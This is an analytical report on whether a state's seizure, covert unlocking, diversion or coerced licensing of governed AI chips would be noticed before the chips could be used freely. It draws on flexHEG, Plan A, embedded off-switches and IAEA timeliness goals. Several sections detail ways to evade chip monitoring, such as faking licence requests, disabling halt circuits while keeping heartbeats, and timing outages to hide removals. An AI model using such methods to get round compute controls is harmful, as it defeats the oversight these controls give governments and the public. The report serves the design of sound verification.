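# Whether a state's seizure or unlocking of governed AI chips would be noticed in time

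## Governed AI chips, shared keys and the delay they create

A governed accelerator is an AI chip that runs only under rules or approvals that its owner cannot change alone. Several researchers have proposed such chips as a way for states that distrust one another to limit each other's use of AI. In the versions considered here, approvals come from several independent states, companies or international bodies, each holding a secret cryptographic key. If enough of these keyholders withhold their signatures, the chips stop or work only under tighter limits.

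The host state, where the chips are located, has police, soldiers and engineers, and could occupy a data centre in an afternoon. Occupying it would not produce a foreign keyholder's signature, so the state would have to coerce the keyholders or make the chips run without valid approval, which is called unlocking. The delay window is the time from the start of such an attempt until the state can use the chips freely at scale. Its length is uncertain, and it helps other governments or the host state's own citizens only if they learn of the attempt before the window closes.

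### AI accelerators and why their number matters

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for machine learning arithmetic, chiefly multiplying large grids of numbers, and it does much of this work in parallel. The capacity of one well-known accelerator, Nvidia's H100, is commonly used as a unit, so a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents can do the work of 100,000 H100s, whatever mix of chips it contains. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

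Developers use accelerators for training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a leading model takes many thousands of linked accelerators weeks or months, and the number of chips then limits how many copies of the model can run at once. A government that had obtained a powerful model's weights could run only a few copies if it had few chips, but with a large data centre it could run very many for weapons research, hacking or surveillance.

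Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. They waste much of their nominal power because their many small chips have limited memory and are slow to pass data to one another. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to an estimate cited in the same essay, and no state could assemble that many in secret.

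Computing power is also easier to count than most of what goes into AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists useful properties of computing power, including that inspectors can measure it, in operations per second, memory or connections between devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it. A hundred thousand accelerators need buildings, cooling and a large supply of electricity, while an algorithm fits on a memory stick. This is why people who want to restrain AI by agreement often start with the chips.

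### How a chip can need several approvals

The basic tool is the digital signature. A keyholder signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. A designer can store several keyholders' public keys in a chip and add a small security processor that blocks the chip's work unless it finds a valid operating licence. The licence is a signed approval that expires after a set time or amount of computation. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described this idea in 2024 as "offline licensing", according to Ammann's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

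With several keyholders, the designer must choose how many signatures a licence needs. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* keyholders, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips, and *k* coerced signatures are enough to keep them running. In a three-of-five scheme both numbers are three. Requiring five of five makes coercion much harder, since the host state must coerce every keyholder, but it also lets any one of them shut down the whole system out of spite or by accident. Every choice of *k* involves this trade-off. The count also assumes that the keyholders are independent. Five companies with headquarters in one capital may act as a single keyholder if the government there decides to coerce them.

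Proposals often mention licences and kill switches together, but the two work differently when communication fails. A licensed chip stops unless its licence is renewed, so if a host state cuts the cables, its chips will stop when their current licences expire. A kill switch works only if a command gets through, so a host state that cuts the cables first may have disabled it. A seizing government therefore faces different problems in each case, and outsiders have different reasons to act quickly.

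### Three published arrangements

The most detailed engineering proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research-funding agency ARIA, sets out how states could use it. Each AI chip would carry a "guarantee processor", a second, trusted processor that can make checkable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect this processor. In the basic configuration, a group of approvers must agree to each change in the processor's rules, with a supermajority vote as the alternative. Updates expire after a limited time, and a baseline ruleset serves as the fallback. If approval lapses, the chip may therefore return to the baseline rules rather than switch off, which would make the lapse less conspicuous.

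Aarne and Petrie also consider states that do not trust one another's engineers. Two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also build an enclosure, with one nested inside the other. Aarne and Petrie accept that this raises costs, but suggest that a buyer might tolerate, for example, a rise in overhead from 5% to 10%. They are less confident about the physical defences than about the software, because engineers can check a program or a logical design after the fact far more rigorously than a casing. A state with physical possession of the chips would probably attack the casing first.

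Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to chip manufacture, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The stated purpose is to guard against American defection, for instance if the United States took full control of the data centres once AGI existed.

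The switches matter because of the project's voting rules. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine countries named. An American government that seized the data centres on its soil would therefore hold half the chips but, in theory, no usable weights. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The note does not settle whether one founder could use a kill switch alone, or how the command would reach a building that American troops had surrounded.

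In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and delay its creation until 2040. The group does not predict that governments will adopt the plan. It calls the resulting balance "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, this means that if the deal broke down, computing power added since the deal could be destroyed, for example through kill switches held by the rival.

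Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes the steps before that. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors to the other's facilities. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Software on the chips would eventually let either country halt their work at any time, but according to a footnote, the technology might not be ready, in which case the governments would have to use cruder kill switches. Lui (2026) reports in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that the plan's verification supplement proposes to check first that chips run only inference, and to allow verified training later.

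Plan A is a two-of-two scheme, under which neither government could keep the chips running against the other's will or gain anything by coercing its own companies. It would also leave a great deal of hardware for somebody to seize. *Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the restricted chips "dry tinder". He objects that the plan would let the world build much more computing power while barring its use for the most dangerous research, and that if the rules collapsed, developers could quickly redirect all of it. The larger the governed stock, the more a state would gain from unlocking it, and the more reason it would have to shorten the delay window.

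### What exists and what is on paper

No multi-keyholder system is known to be in operation, though some of the parts exist separately. Aarne and Petrie point to commercial security modules, tamper-resistant hardware and open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip. They also warn that companies built most of the commercial products for lower stakes and against attackers weaker than a government. A lock that protects a manufacturer's software from a customer has not been tested against a national laboratory with unlimited access to the chip.

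The monitoring tools are at an earlier stage. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) placed a Rogowski coil, a sensor that measures current from outside a cable, on the supply to an accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator interleaved training with declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

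That is fast enough for any purpose discussed here, but in the same experiment the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a hall of 10,000 produced alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 an hour and would need some way of combining them before they could act on any. The experiment also showed that an operator could blind the monitor without setting off any alarm by running forbidden training while it was learning what normal work looks like.

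*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This fits the assessment in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that physical inspection to locate chips could begin immediately, provided that the inspectors can get into the buildings. *Introducing Plan A* is more hopeful and estimates that the plan's monitoring technology is one to two years from ready.

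Law and commerce have moved towards the narrower goal of knowing who has the chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules, connected with sales of certain chips to China, that require chipmakers to identify their customers and certify their physical security. An analysis published by Fudan University notes that members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills in May 2025, each called the Chip Security Act, to require location verification in controlled chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists export checks that policymakers could put in place in about a year. Such controls could help reveal a missing shipment, but none of them would let a foreign government stop a chip that is already running, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to resist anything that looks as if it might. In August 2025, when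 Washington was looking for ways to curb smuggling, The Spokesman-Review reported that Nvidia had recently declared that its chips contain no "backdoors".

Diplomacy is further behind than engineering. The United States and China have a proposed dialogue on AI risk, following a summit between presidents Trump and Xi. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that it should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation. Such an exchange would fall far short of a shared veto over each other's data centres.

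### Four routes around the locks

A host state that wanted unrestricted use of governed AI chips could act openly or in secret, and could attack either the chips or the people who approve their use.

In an overt seizure, the government takes control of a data centre and then tries to unlock the chips, as in MacAskill's case of an American takeover after the creation of AGI. Everyone nearby would know about the seizure, but they might not know whether the government was trying to use the chips or only protecting them, and they would not know how the technical work was going.

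Covert unlocking means defeating the chips' locks on site while the data centre appears to run normally. Technicians might take a few racks out of service each night for "maintenance", alter the chips and return them to normal use until enough were ready. Aarne and Petrie list secret tampering inside a known data centre among the threats to flexHEG, and note that a state trying to escape limits on AI development would have to compromise a large number of chips. Altering so many gives observers more chances to notice, unless the attackers find one flaw that lets them unlock every chip of the same design.

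Diversion moves the chips from a known site to an undeclared one. A data-centre operator could report 2,000 accelerators as burnt out, send crates of scrap to the recycler and ship the working chips to a hall inside a military base. Nobody is watching the hall, so the state can then work on unlocking the chips without hurrying. The best opportunity to notice the diversion comes early, while the chips are in transit or when somebody counts what remains at the data centre.

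In compelled licensing, the state coerces keyholders into issuing valid approvals, so it doesn't have to break any locks. If a scheme requires approval from three of five keyholders and three are on the state's territory, the state could serve each of them with a secret court order or detain the few employees who have access to the keys. The chips would receive correct signatures on schedule, and no technical monitor would detect a problem. This route could also have the shortest delay window, perhaps only as long as it takes to coerce the three keyholders.

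A state could combine these and prepare any of them years ahead. Aarne and Petrie add that somebody could compromise the chips during manufacture so that they can later operate outside the rules and send false reports. A host state with influence over the factory might then face no meaningful delay when it acted, and most of the evidence would be at the factory and date from when the chips were made.

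### Who could notice, and whom they would have to tell

Foreign keyholders are the outsiders with the most direct connection to the chips. They would see licence requests stop or change oddly, and they would know if someone was threatening them. The chip maker knows the design best, and a government in a hurry might well ask its engineers for help, which would be a warning. Site staff would see opened racks, unfamiliar visitors and colleagues sent home, but they are within the host state's reach, unlike keyholders in other countries.

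The intelligence services of other states are further away. Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for attempts at circumvention and pass what they find to an international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons programmes. Journalists can receive leaks and work from open sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared companies' announcements with satellite pictures of two large data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the announcements did not always match the pictures. The public would usually be the last to find out and, except in an overt seizure, would depend on somebody else's account that it could not check.

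Which of these observers matters most depends on whom the seizure threatens. If the host state is a foreign adversary, a warning can be effective even if it stays secret. A foreign keyholder or an intelligence service tells its own government, and a few officials decide whether to withhold licences, trigger a kill switch, impose sanctions or threaten force. These officials need good evidence, but they do not need to persuade the public.

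Another problem arises if a government acts against its own constitution, for example if a president orders the seizure of a data centre in order to govern without the legislature. The national intelligence service would then answer to the person it should be reporting on. Foreign keyholders may know exactly what is happening, but the president can dismiss their warning as interference, and under Plan A the only foreign keyholder would be the country's main rival. The people who could stop the attempt are legislators, judges, officers, civil servants and voters, so the warning has to reach and convince many people outside the president's control. The most useful witnesses would probably be the data-centre staff and the domestic keyholders, who are also the easiest for the government to silence.

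Such a seizure might even begin lawfully. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A objected that the scenario omits the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. The reader pointed to past nationalisations and to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over private industry. An order under that act would at first look like a dramatic but ordinary use of emergency powers. Staff and legislators would have to decide whether it was something worse while engineers were already working to unlock the chips.

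## When a warning counts as timely

A warning that a government is unlocking AI chips is useful only while somebody can still act on it. Suppose that unlocking the chips in a data centre takes *U* days of work, and that the host state has secretly completed *H* days of that work before it does anything in the open. When its soldiers take over the building, *U* − *H* days of work remain. In that time, outsiders have to notice the attempt, make sure that they have understood it, and tell the people who could respond. The warning is timely only if

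detection lag + confirmation lag + publication lag < *U* − *H*

and the difference between the two sides is the time left for a response.

In a hypothetical example, a host state needs 120 days to unlock its chips and has secretly done 90 days of the work before it seizes the data centre, so 30 days remain. Foreign keyholders notice the seizure within 3 days. Experts take another 14 days to establish that engineers are attacking the locks and not just guarding the building, and the evidence reaches the public 7 days later. That takes 24 days in total, leaving 6 for courts, legislators or other governments to respond. If the state had done 100 days of the work beforehand, only 20 would remain, and the public would learn of the attempt 4 days after it had succeeded.

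Each extra day of secret work removes a day of response time, and in this example none is left once *H* reaches 96. Shorter lags add response time. If the experts could confirm the attempt in 4 days instead of 14, a state that had done 100 days of secret work would again leave its opponents 6 days to respond. Outsiders would not know *U* or *H*, however, and a modest error in estimating either could determine whether a warning is timely. If unlocking took 100 days instead of 120, the state with 90 days of preparation would finish two weeks before the public heard about the attempt.

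*H* measures work rather than calendar time. If a small secret team needed two years to do what a national programme could do in 90 days, *H* would still be 90.

Without an open seizure, the time outsiders have is counted from a different point. In covert unlocking, it runs from the first sign of the work until the work is finished, and the work may already be finished when that sign appears. In compelled licensing, *U* is only the time it takes to coerce enough keyholders.

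### Why a few sample chips matter so much

To unlock a data centre, engineers must find a method that defeats the lock and then apply it to every chip they want to use. A small team can look for the method in a laboratory with a handful of chips. Applying it requires access to the whole stock, which is much harder to hide.

How much of the work a state can do in secret therefore depends on the kind of attack. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that technicians must spend two hours on each of 100,000 chips and have 100 workbenches in use around the clock. They would need 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, however well they had prepared. If the state instead forges a licence or exploits a flaw in the chips' software, it can unlock all the chips more or less at once. Nearly all of *U* is then research, and the state can finish nearly all of that research before it visibly moves to seize the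 chips.

In the worst case Aarne and Petrie describe, a state secretly discovers a vulnerability that lets it quickly compromise a very large number of flexHEG devices. If changes to the chips' rules need that state's signature, it can also block any change that would threaten its advantage by refusing to sign. It would then be the only state the rules did not bind. They think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

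A state could easily obtain sample chips. Any government that hosts a large data centre has thousands of them on its territory, and some will fail and be scrapped. This is one reason to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. They also propose giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. This would probably strengthen the design, but a state could use the same programme to practise attacks. Keeping the design secret would not help much, because the states most likely to attack the system are its own members, who would know how it works.

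Inspectors who test chips at random are unlikely to find such a small project. If they test a share *p* of all devices, and *n* devices have been altered, their chance of testing at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie apply this to finished chips leaving the factory. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. (Their footnote mistakenly labels the expression as the chance that the sample contains no compromised devices.) For ten altered chips, the chance is 1%.

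This makes secret preparation the most important unknown in the timing condition. Ten chips in a laboratory draw little power, need no new building and would barely show in a count of missed licence renewals. Outsiders could learn of the work from a participant or through espionage. Otherwise they would have to guess *H*.

### How long the locks might hold

Published designs give more detail on how an attacker might proceed than on how long the attack would take. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator. Each block stops an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, unless the block has recently received a valid licence. To use the chip freely, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so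 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

The design is meant mainly to make each chip laborious to unlock. On the most advanced chips, the circuits are finer than most common ion-beam tools can edit, and an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip. If this works, a state would have to do much of the work after seizing the chips, however long it had practised. Petrie does not estimate how long the main design would resist a state. The main adversary in the paper is a private group working in secret with perhaps a billion dollars. A government openly trying to unlock chips it holds would be harder to resist, because it may have helped to design or manufacture them and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

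The paper gives one time estimate, for a variant that uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows, and every licence must reproduce 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, about 100 licences would have revealed at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about half of the 50 bits in the next licence and would have to guess the other 25, which have 2^25 (about 34 million) possible combinations. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying them all would take about a year.

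This figure is a poor guide to *U* because it depends on the chip's age and covers only guessing. After one year, licences issued at the same rate would have revealed only 1,000 bits, and guessing the remaining 45 or so would take more than a million years. A laboratory that could read the stored bits directly would not need to guess, although Petrie recommends giving every block different secrets so that reading one does not unlock many.

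A weakness in the cryptography would be more serious, since an attacker who could forge licences would not have to edit any circuits. Petrie therefore recommends using several different algorithms in each chip, including some that can resist quantum computers, along with some blocks that need no cryptography. In the main design the public keys are part of the circuit, which prevents tampering but also means nobody can replace them if the algorithm turns out to be weak.

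AI models can already find flaws in software, so a delay estimated today may not last as long as the chips do. AI could help most with finding a flaw in the lock, which is also the easiest part of the work to hide. That would shorten *U* and let a state do a larger share of the work in advance. AI would be less help to technicians who have to open 100,000 tamper-resistant cases by hand. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to find flaws before the design is fixed in silicon, while an attacker can keep looking for years.

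### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar timing condition. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures this material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, set at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon.

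In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA said that the time between diversion and detection should be about as long as the conversion time, unless it had already concluded that the state had no undeclared material or activities. It also set timeliness goals, which determined how often inspectors should check the material.

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
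|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA's conversion times already allow for secret preparation. The agency assumes that the state has done everything it could do without the diverted material, including building the necessary factories, testing the process with substitute materials and making the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Inspectors therefore do not have to guess *H*.

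The designers of a chip agreement could do the same by assuming that the host state already knows how to defeat the lock and counting only the time it needs to unlock all the chips. With 100 workbenches and 100,000 chips, this would take the 83 days calculated earlier. If the state can forge licences, the time would be close to zero, and no warning that began with the seizure could be timely.

The nuclear goals also had problems. According to the physicist Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group proposed the original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Cochran found the shortest conversion time realistic because, by his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the matching timeliness goal was a month.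 Inspectors could meet that goal and still discover the diversion weeks after the state had made the parts.

Cochran also thought a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state. It was not even long enough for the IAEA's staff to report to the agency's board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council. In practice, the IAEA inspected less often than its goals required because it lacked resources and member states resisted. An inspection schedule for chips could fail in the same way if it were based on what inspectors can manage and then called timely.

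The fixed goals have since become less prominent. The 2022 glossary, the current edition, keeps the conversion times and still includes timeliness in the inspection goal, but its section on safeguards concepts no longer lists one month, three months and one year. The IAEA says the new edition reflects a greater emphasis on the "State as a whole". For each state, the agency can now set targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. In 2017, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, noted that some inspection guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals, though the IAEA's yearly report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them.

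A significant quantity would be harder to define for chips than for plutonium. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can then run on a few. A state that wants to steal a model's weights could need even fewer, since Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a model from governed hardware may require compromising only one device.

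The number also changes over time. According to estimates cited by Barnett, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need between about 170 and 3,300 in a year. Since *U* includes the work of unlocking enough chips to be useful, it would shrink too, even if nobody found a better way to attack the lock. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has been much more stable, although Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the IAEA's quantities were about eight times too high.

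### Combining several warning signals

Several unreliable signals may together give a more reliable warning. If the signals are independent and each has its own probability *p* of giving a warning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − Π(1 − *p*), where Π(1 − *p*) is the product of each signal's chance of failing. The sampling formula above is the special case in which every *p* is the same. For this calculation to be useful here, *p* must be the chance of a warning before the deadline. A yearly inspection that is certain to reveal an altered chip adds little if the state needs only a month.

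Five signals from inside the host state could provide a warning: cameras, inspectors' visits, power readings, reports from staff and complaints from domestic keyholders. If each has a 40% chance of producing a warning in time and they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%. At least one would therefore succeed about 92% of the time.

Now suppose that the government has an even chance of suppressing all five signals at once, by closing the site, taking over the cameras and detaining the people who might talk. When it fails, each signal has an 80% chance of working. Each still works 40% of the time overall, so anyone who tested the signals separately would see no difference. But the chance that at least one gives a timely warning is only about 50%. Adding more signals that the government could suppress along with these five cannot raise the chance above 50%, because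 half the time it would silence them all.

One signal outside the government's control would help more. If a foreign keyholder independently had a 40% chance of giving a timely warning, the overall chance of one would rise from 50% to 70%. Aarne and Petrie's plan for chip factories follows similar reasoning. It would place representatives of every major bloc on site and send finished guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing facilities, so an attacker would have to defeat several checks that no single government controls.

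False alarms accumulate in the same way. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 5% or less as the usual limit on the probability of a false alarm in its accounting checks. Five independent signals, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 23% of checks. Somebody must investigate each false alarm, and may be slower to believe the next alarm. More signals could therefore shorten the detection lag but lengthen the confirmation lag.

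### Could a state win within hours?

The analysis so far treats the state as having won the race once it can use the chips freely, but the state might still need time to do anything decisive with them. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered an agreement under which chips prove what they are doing but do not block forbidden work. A state could break such an agreement at any moment, but if the proofs arrive almost in real time, its rivals would know at once and could abandon their own restraint. The state would have to gain a decisive advantage before they responded, perhaps within hours. Aarne and Petrie judged that this did not seem particularly plausible at the time.

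The argument relies on a fast response as well as fast detection. Two governments that receive the same data directly might react within hours. If the response depends on legislators or voters, who first need experts to explain the evidence, the lags in the illustrative example give the state 24 days before anyone begins to respond. Whether the warning is timely then depends on what a government could achieve in several weeks with a large number of AI systems.

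Further AI progress makes those weeks look more dangerous. In 2026 Barnett saw no clear sign that progress was slowing, and pointed out that models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve AI methods without a large new training run. A state could run such models on the first few thousand unlocked chips while technicians were still unlocking the rest. Aarne and Petrie's judgement offers little reassurance where the response would take weeks, although none of this shows that a decisive act could succeed within hours.

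When chips enforce the rules themselves, a state must defeat the locks before it can break the agreement, but its rivals' chips are locked too. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that had secretly found a way around the locks could gain a longer lead, because its rivals would need time to unlock their own chips. In the illustrative example, a rival that had prepared nothing and could not get the necessary signatures would need 120 days to unlock its chips, while a timely warning would have given it 6 days.

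This also matters for deterrence. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rival blocs, even a 10% perceived risk of catastrophe from an AI race could keep both in an agreement. The result assumes that each side values winning only moderately more than the existing balance of power, and that the first to defect has no more than a 75% chance of winning. Secret preparation would raise that chance. It would also give every other member a reason to have its own engineers practise in secret on a few sample chips.

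## Missed licence renewals and location checks

A governed accelerator that needs regular approval has to contact its keyholders regularly, so they may notice if it stops. This signal crosses borders within seconds and does not depend on anyone inside the host state. But chips also stop making contact for innocent reasons, and a careful state could keep the messages coming after seizing control of the chips.

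### How a chip renews its licence

Petrie's embedded off-switch, the design with thousands of small security blocks in every chip, shows how the exchange could work. Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the authoriser, which in a shared system would be the group of keyholders. The message would probably pass through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance is zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

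The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one from any earlier licence at about 1 in 10^25.

Petrie earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, using security hardware that chips already contain. Chipmakers could introduce it sooner, but an attacker with advanced tools might defeat it by breaking a single component.

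A working chip has to keep requesting licences, so missed requests could alert the keyholders that it has gone offline. In Petrie's main design, however, these requests can be faked. The blocks store no secrets, which leaves an attacker nothing to extract but also means that they cannot sign their requests. A nonce is only a random number, which a laptop could also generate. A state that had removed 2,000 chips from a data centre could therefore keep sending requests on their behalf. The licences it received would be useless, so the lock would still work, but the keyholders would see no gap in the requests. To prevent this, each chip would need a secret identity key for signing its requests, and a state with enough skill might extract that key.

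### How long a licence should last

Petrie suggests licences that last for days. Engineers then have time to restore a failed connection or send the messages another way, such as by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. But a chip with three days of allowance left doesn't need to make contact, so keyholders learn nothing from its silence until those three days are over.

A state that seized the chips could also use them until the allowance ran out, without defeating any locks. It would have to keep them switched on, because the allowance resets to zero at every restart. Chips moved to another building would therefore arrive locked.

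How quickly the keyholders notice a problem also depends on when the licences expire. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips with four-day licences, and the expiry times are spread evenly, so about 25,000 renewals are due each day. If the whole site disconnects, more than 1,000 chips will miss a renewal within the first hour. If all the licences expire at the same moment, the keyholders may see nothing for four days. A smaller theft takes longer to show up, even when the expiry times are spread out. If the state removes 1,000 chips, about 250 will miss a renewal on the first day and the rest over the next three.

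Longer renewal periods make this much worse. If the expiring rule updates in Aarne and Petrie's flexHEG scheme lasted three months and the chips made contact only to renew, the theft of 1,000 chips would cause about 11 missed renewals a day. After 30 days, which was all the time outsiders had in the earlier example, two-thirds of the stolen chips would not yet have missed a renewal.

Designers can avoid much of this trade-off by separating the heartbeat from the licence. A chip could send a signed heartbeat every hour while holding enough allowance for a week. If a cable broke, the chip could keep working for seven days, but the keyholders would know within an hour that a heartbeat was missing. Petrie's design already allows something similar, since the owner can top up the allowance before it runs out, and one of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences a day. More frequent heartbeats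 would also reveal more of the short network faults, and somebody would have to decide which to investigate.

### What the keyholders would see

In an overt seizure, soldiers might cut the cables, and every chip in the building would then miss its next licence renewal. But a government that hoped to use the chips while its engineers worked on the locks would want valid licences for as long as the keyholders would issue them, so it might leave the cables alone and let the requests continue as normal. The keyholders would hear about the seizure from the news and would have to decide whether to keep signing licences. Some might do so if the government said it was guarding the site during an emergency.

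Unlocking chips covertly by hand would take each one offline for about two hours. With the 100 workbenches in the earlier example, about 100 chips would be offline at any moment and 1,200 would pass through the workshop each day, so unlocking every chip in the data centre would take 83 days. Each chip would need a new licence when it restarted. Hourly heartbeats would make this regular pattern easy to find, but daily ones would miss most of the absences. If the state used ten workbenches instead, only ten chips would be offline at a time, but the job would take more than two years.

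After a technician has altered a chip, its heartbeat may still look normal. An attacker can disable the circuit that halts the chip but leave the one that sends nonces intact, so the chip keeps requesting licences it no longer needs. If the state had found a flaw it could exploit through software, the chips might never have to go offline.

Attackers sometimes disturb a chip's voltage or fire a laser at it to make it skip a security check. Petrie suggests adding circuits that detect this and reset the allowance. Each reset would lead to an unscheduled request for a new licence, which might expose a clumsy attack. A competent team would practise first on disconnected chips, which can't send these requests.

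Diversion should be easier to detect than compelled licensing, because the chips leave and do not come back. But a chip in a secret military facility would miss its licence renewals and location checks just as a burnt-out chip would, and the keyholders would have to work out which had happened. Under compelled licensing, they would have no missed renewals or checks to investigate.

### How many silent chips are normal

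Suppose each of 100,000 chips has a 1% chance of being silent on any given day because of a fault, maintenance or a network problem. The keyholders would expect about 1,000 silent chips a day. If the chips fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from its average, is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at about 1,094 silent chips, would give a false alarm roughly once every two years.

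If a state removed 1,000 chips, the count would rise to about 1,990 and the alarm would sound at once. If it removed 50, the count would average about 1,050, and the chance of an alarm on any one day would be about 8%.

These results depend on how reliable the data centre is. Meta reported in 2024 that, during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day. If engineers took four days to fix each one, hardware faults alone would keep about 100 chips, or 0.1%, offline at any time. With so few chips normally offline, the loss of another 50 would be obvious.

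But failures are often connected. A broken network switch or cooling pump can stop a whole row of racks from reporting. The table shows how many standard deviations above its average each theft would push the count. It includes a case in which chips always stop reporting in groups of 100.

| Normal conditions | Standard deviation | 50 chips missing | 1,000 chips missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% silent, independent faults | 31 chips | 1.6 | 31 |
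| 0.1% silent, independent faults | 10 chips | 5 | 100 |
| 1% silent, in groups of 100 | 315 chips | 0.2 | 3.1 |

When faults come in groups, even the theft of 1,000 chips has only slightly more than a 50% chance of setting off the alarm on a given day. Averaging the counts over a longer period helps, but less than one might expect, because a broken chip can go weeks without reporting and the same fault is then counted day after day.

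A power failure could stop every chip at a site from sending heartbeats. A state could deliberately cause an outage, remove some chips while nobody expected a heartbeat, and blame the outage when those chips did not come back online.

### The missing chips problem

If each chip has its own identity key, the keyholders can check individual chips instead of relying on totals. They can list all the chips that have been silent for more than, say, two weeks and ask the state what happened to them. The state's easiest answer is that they broke.

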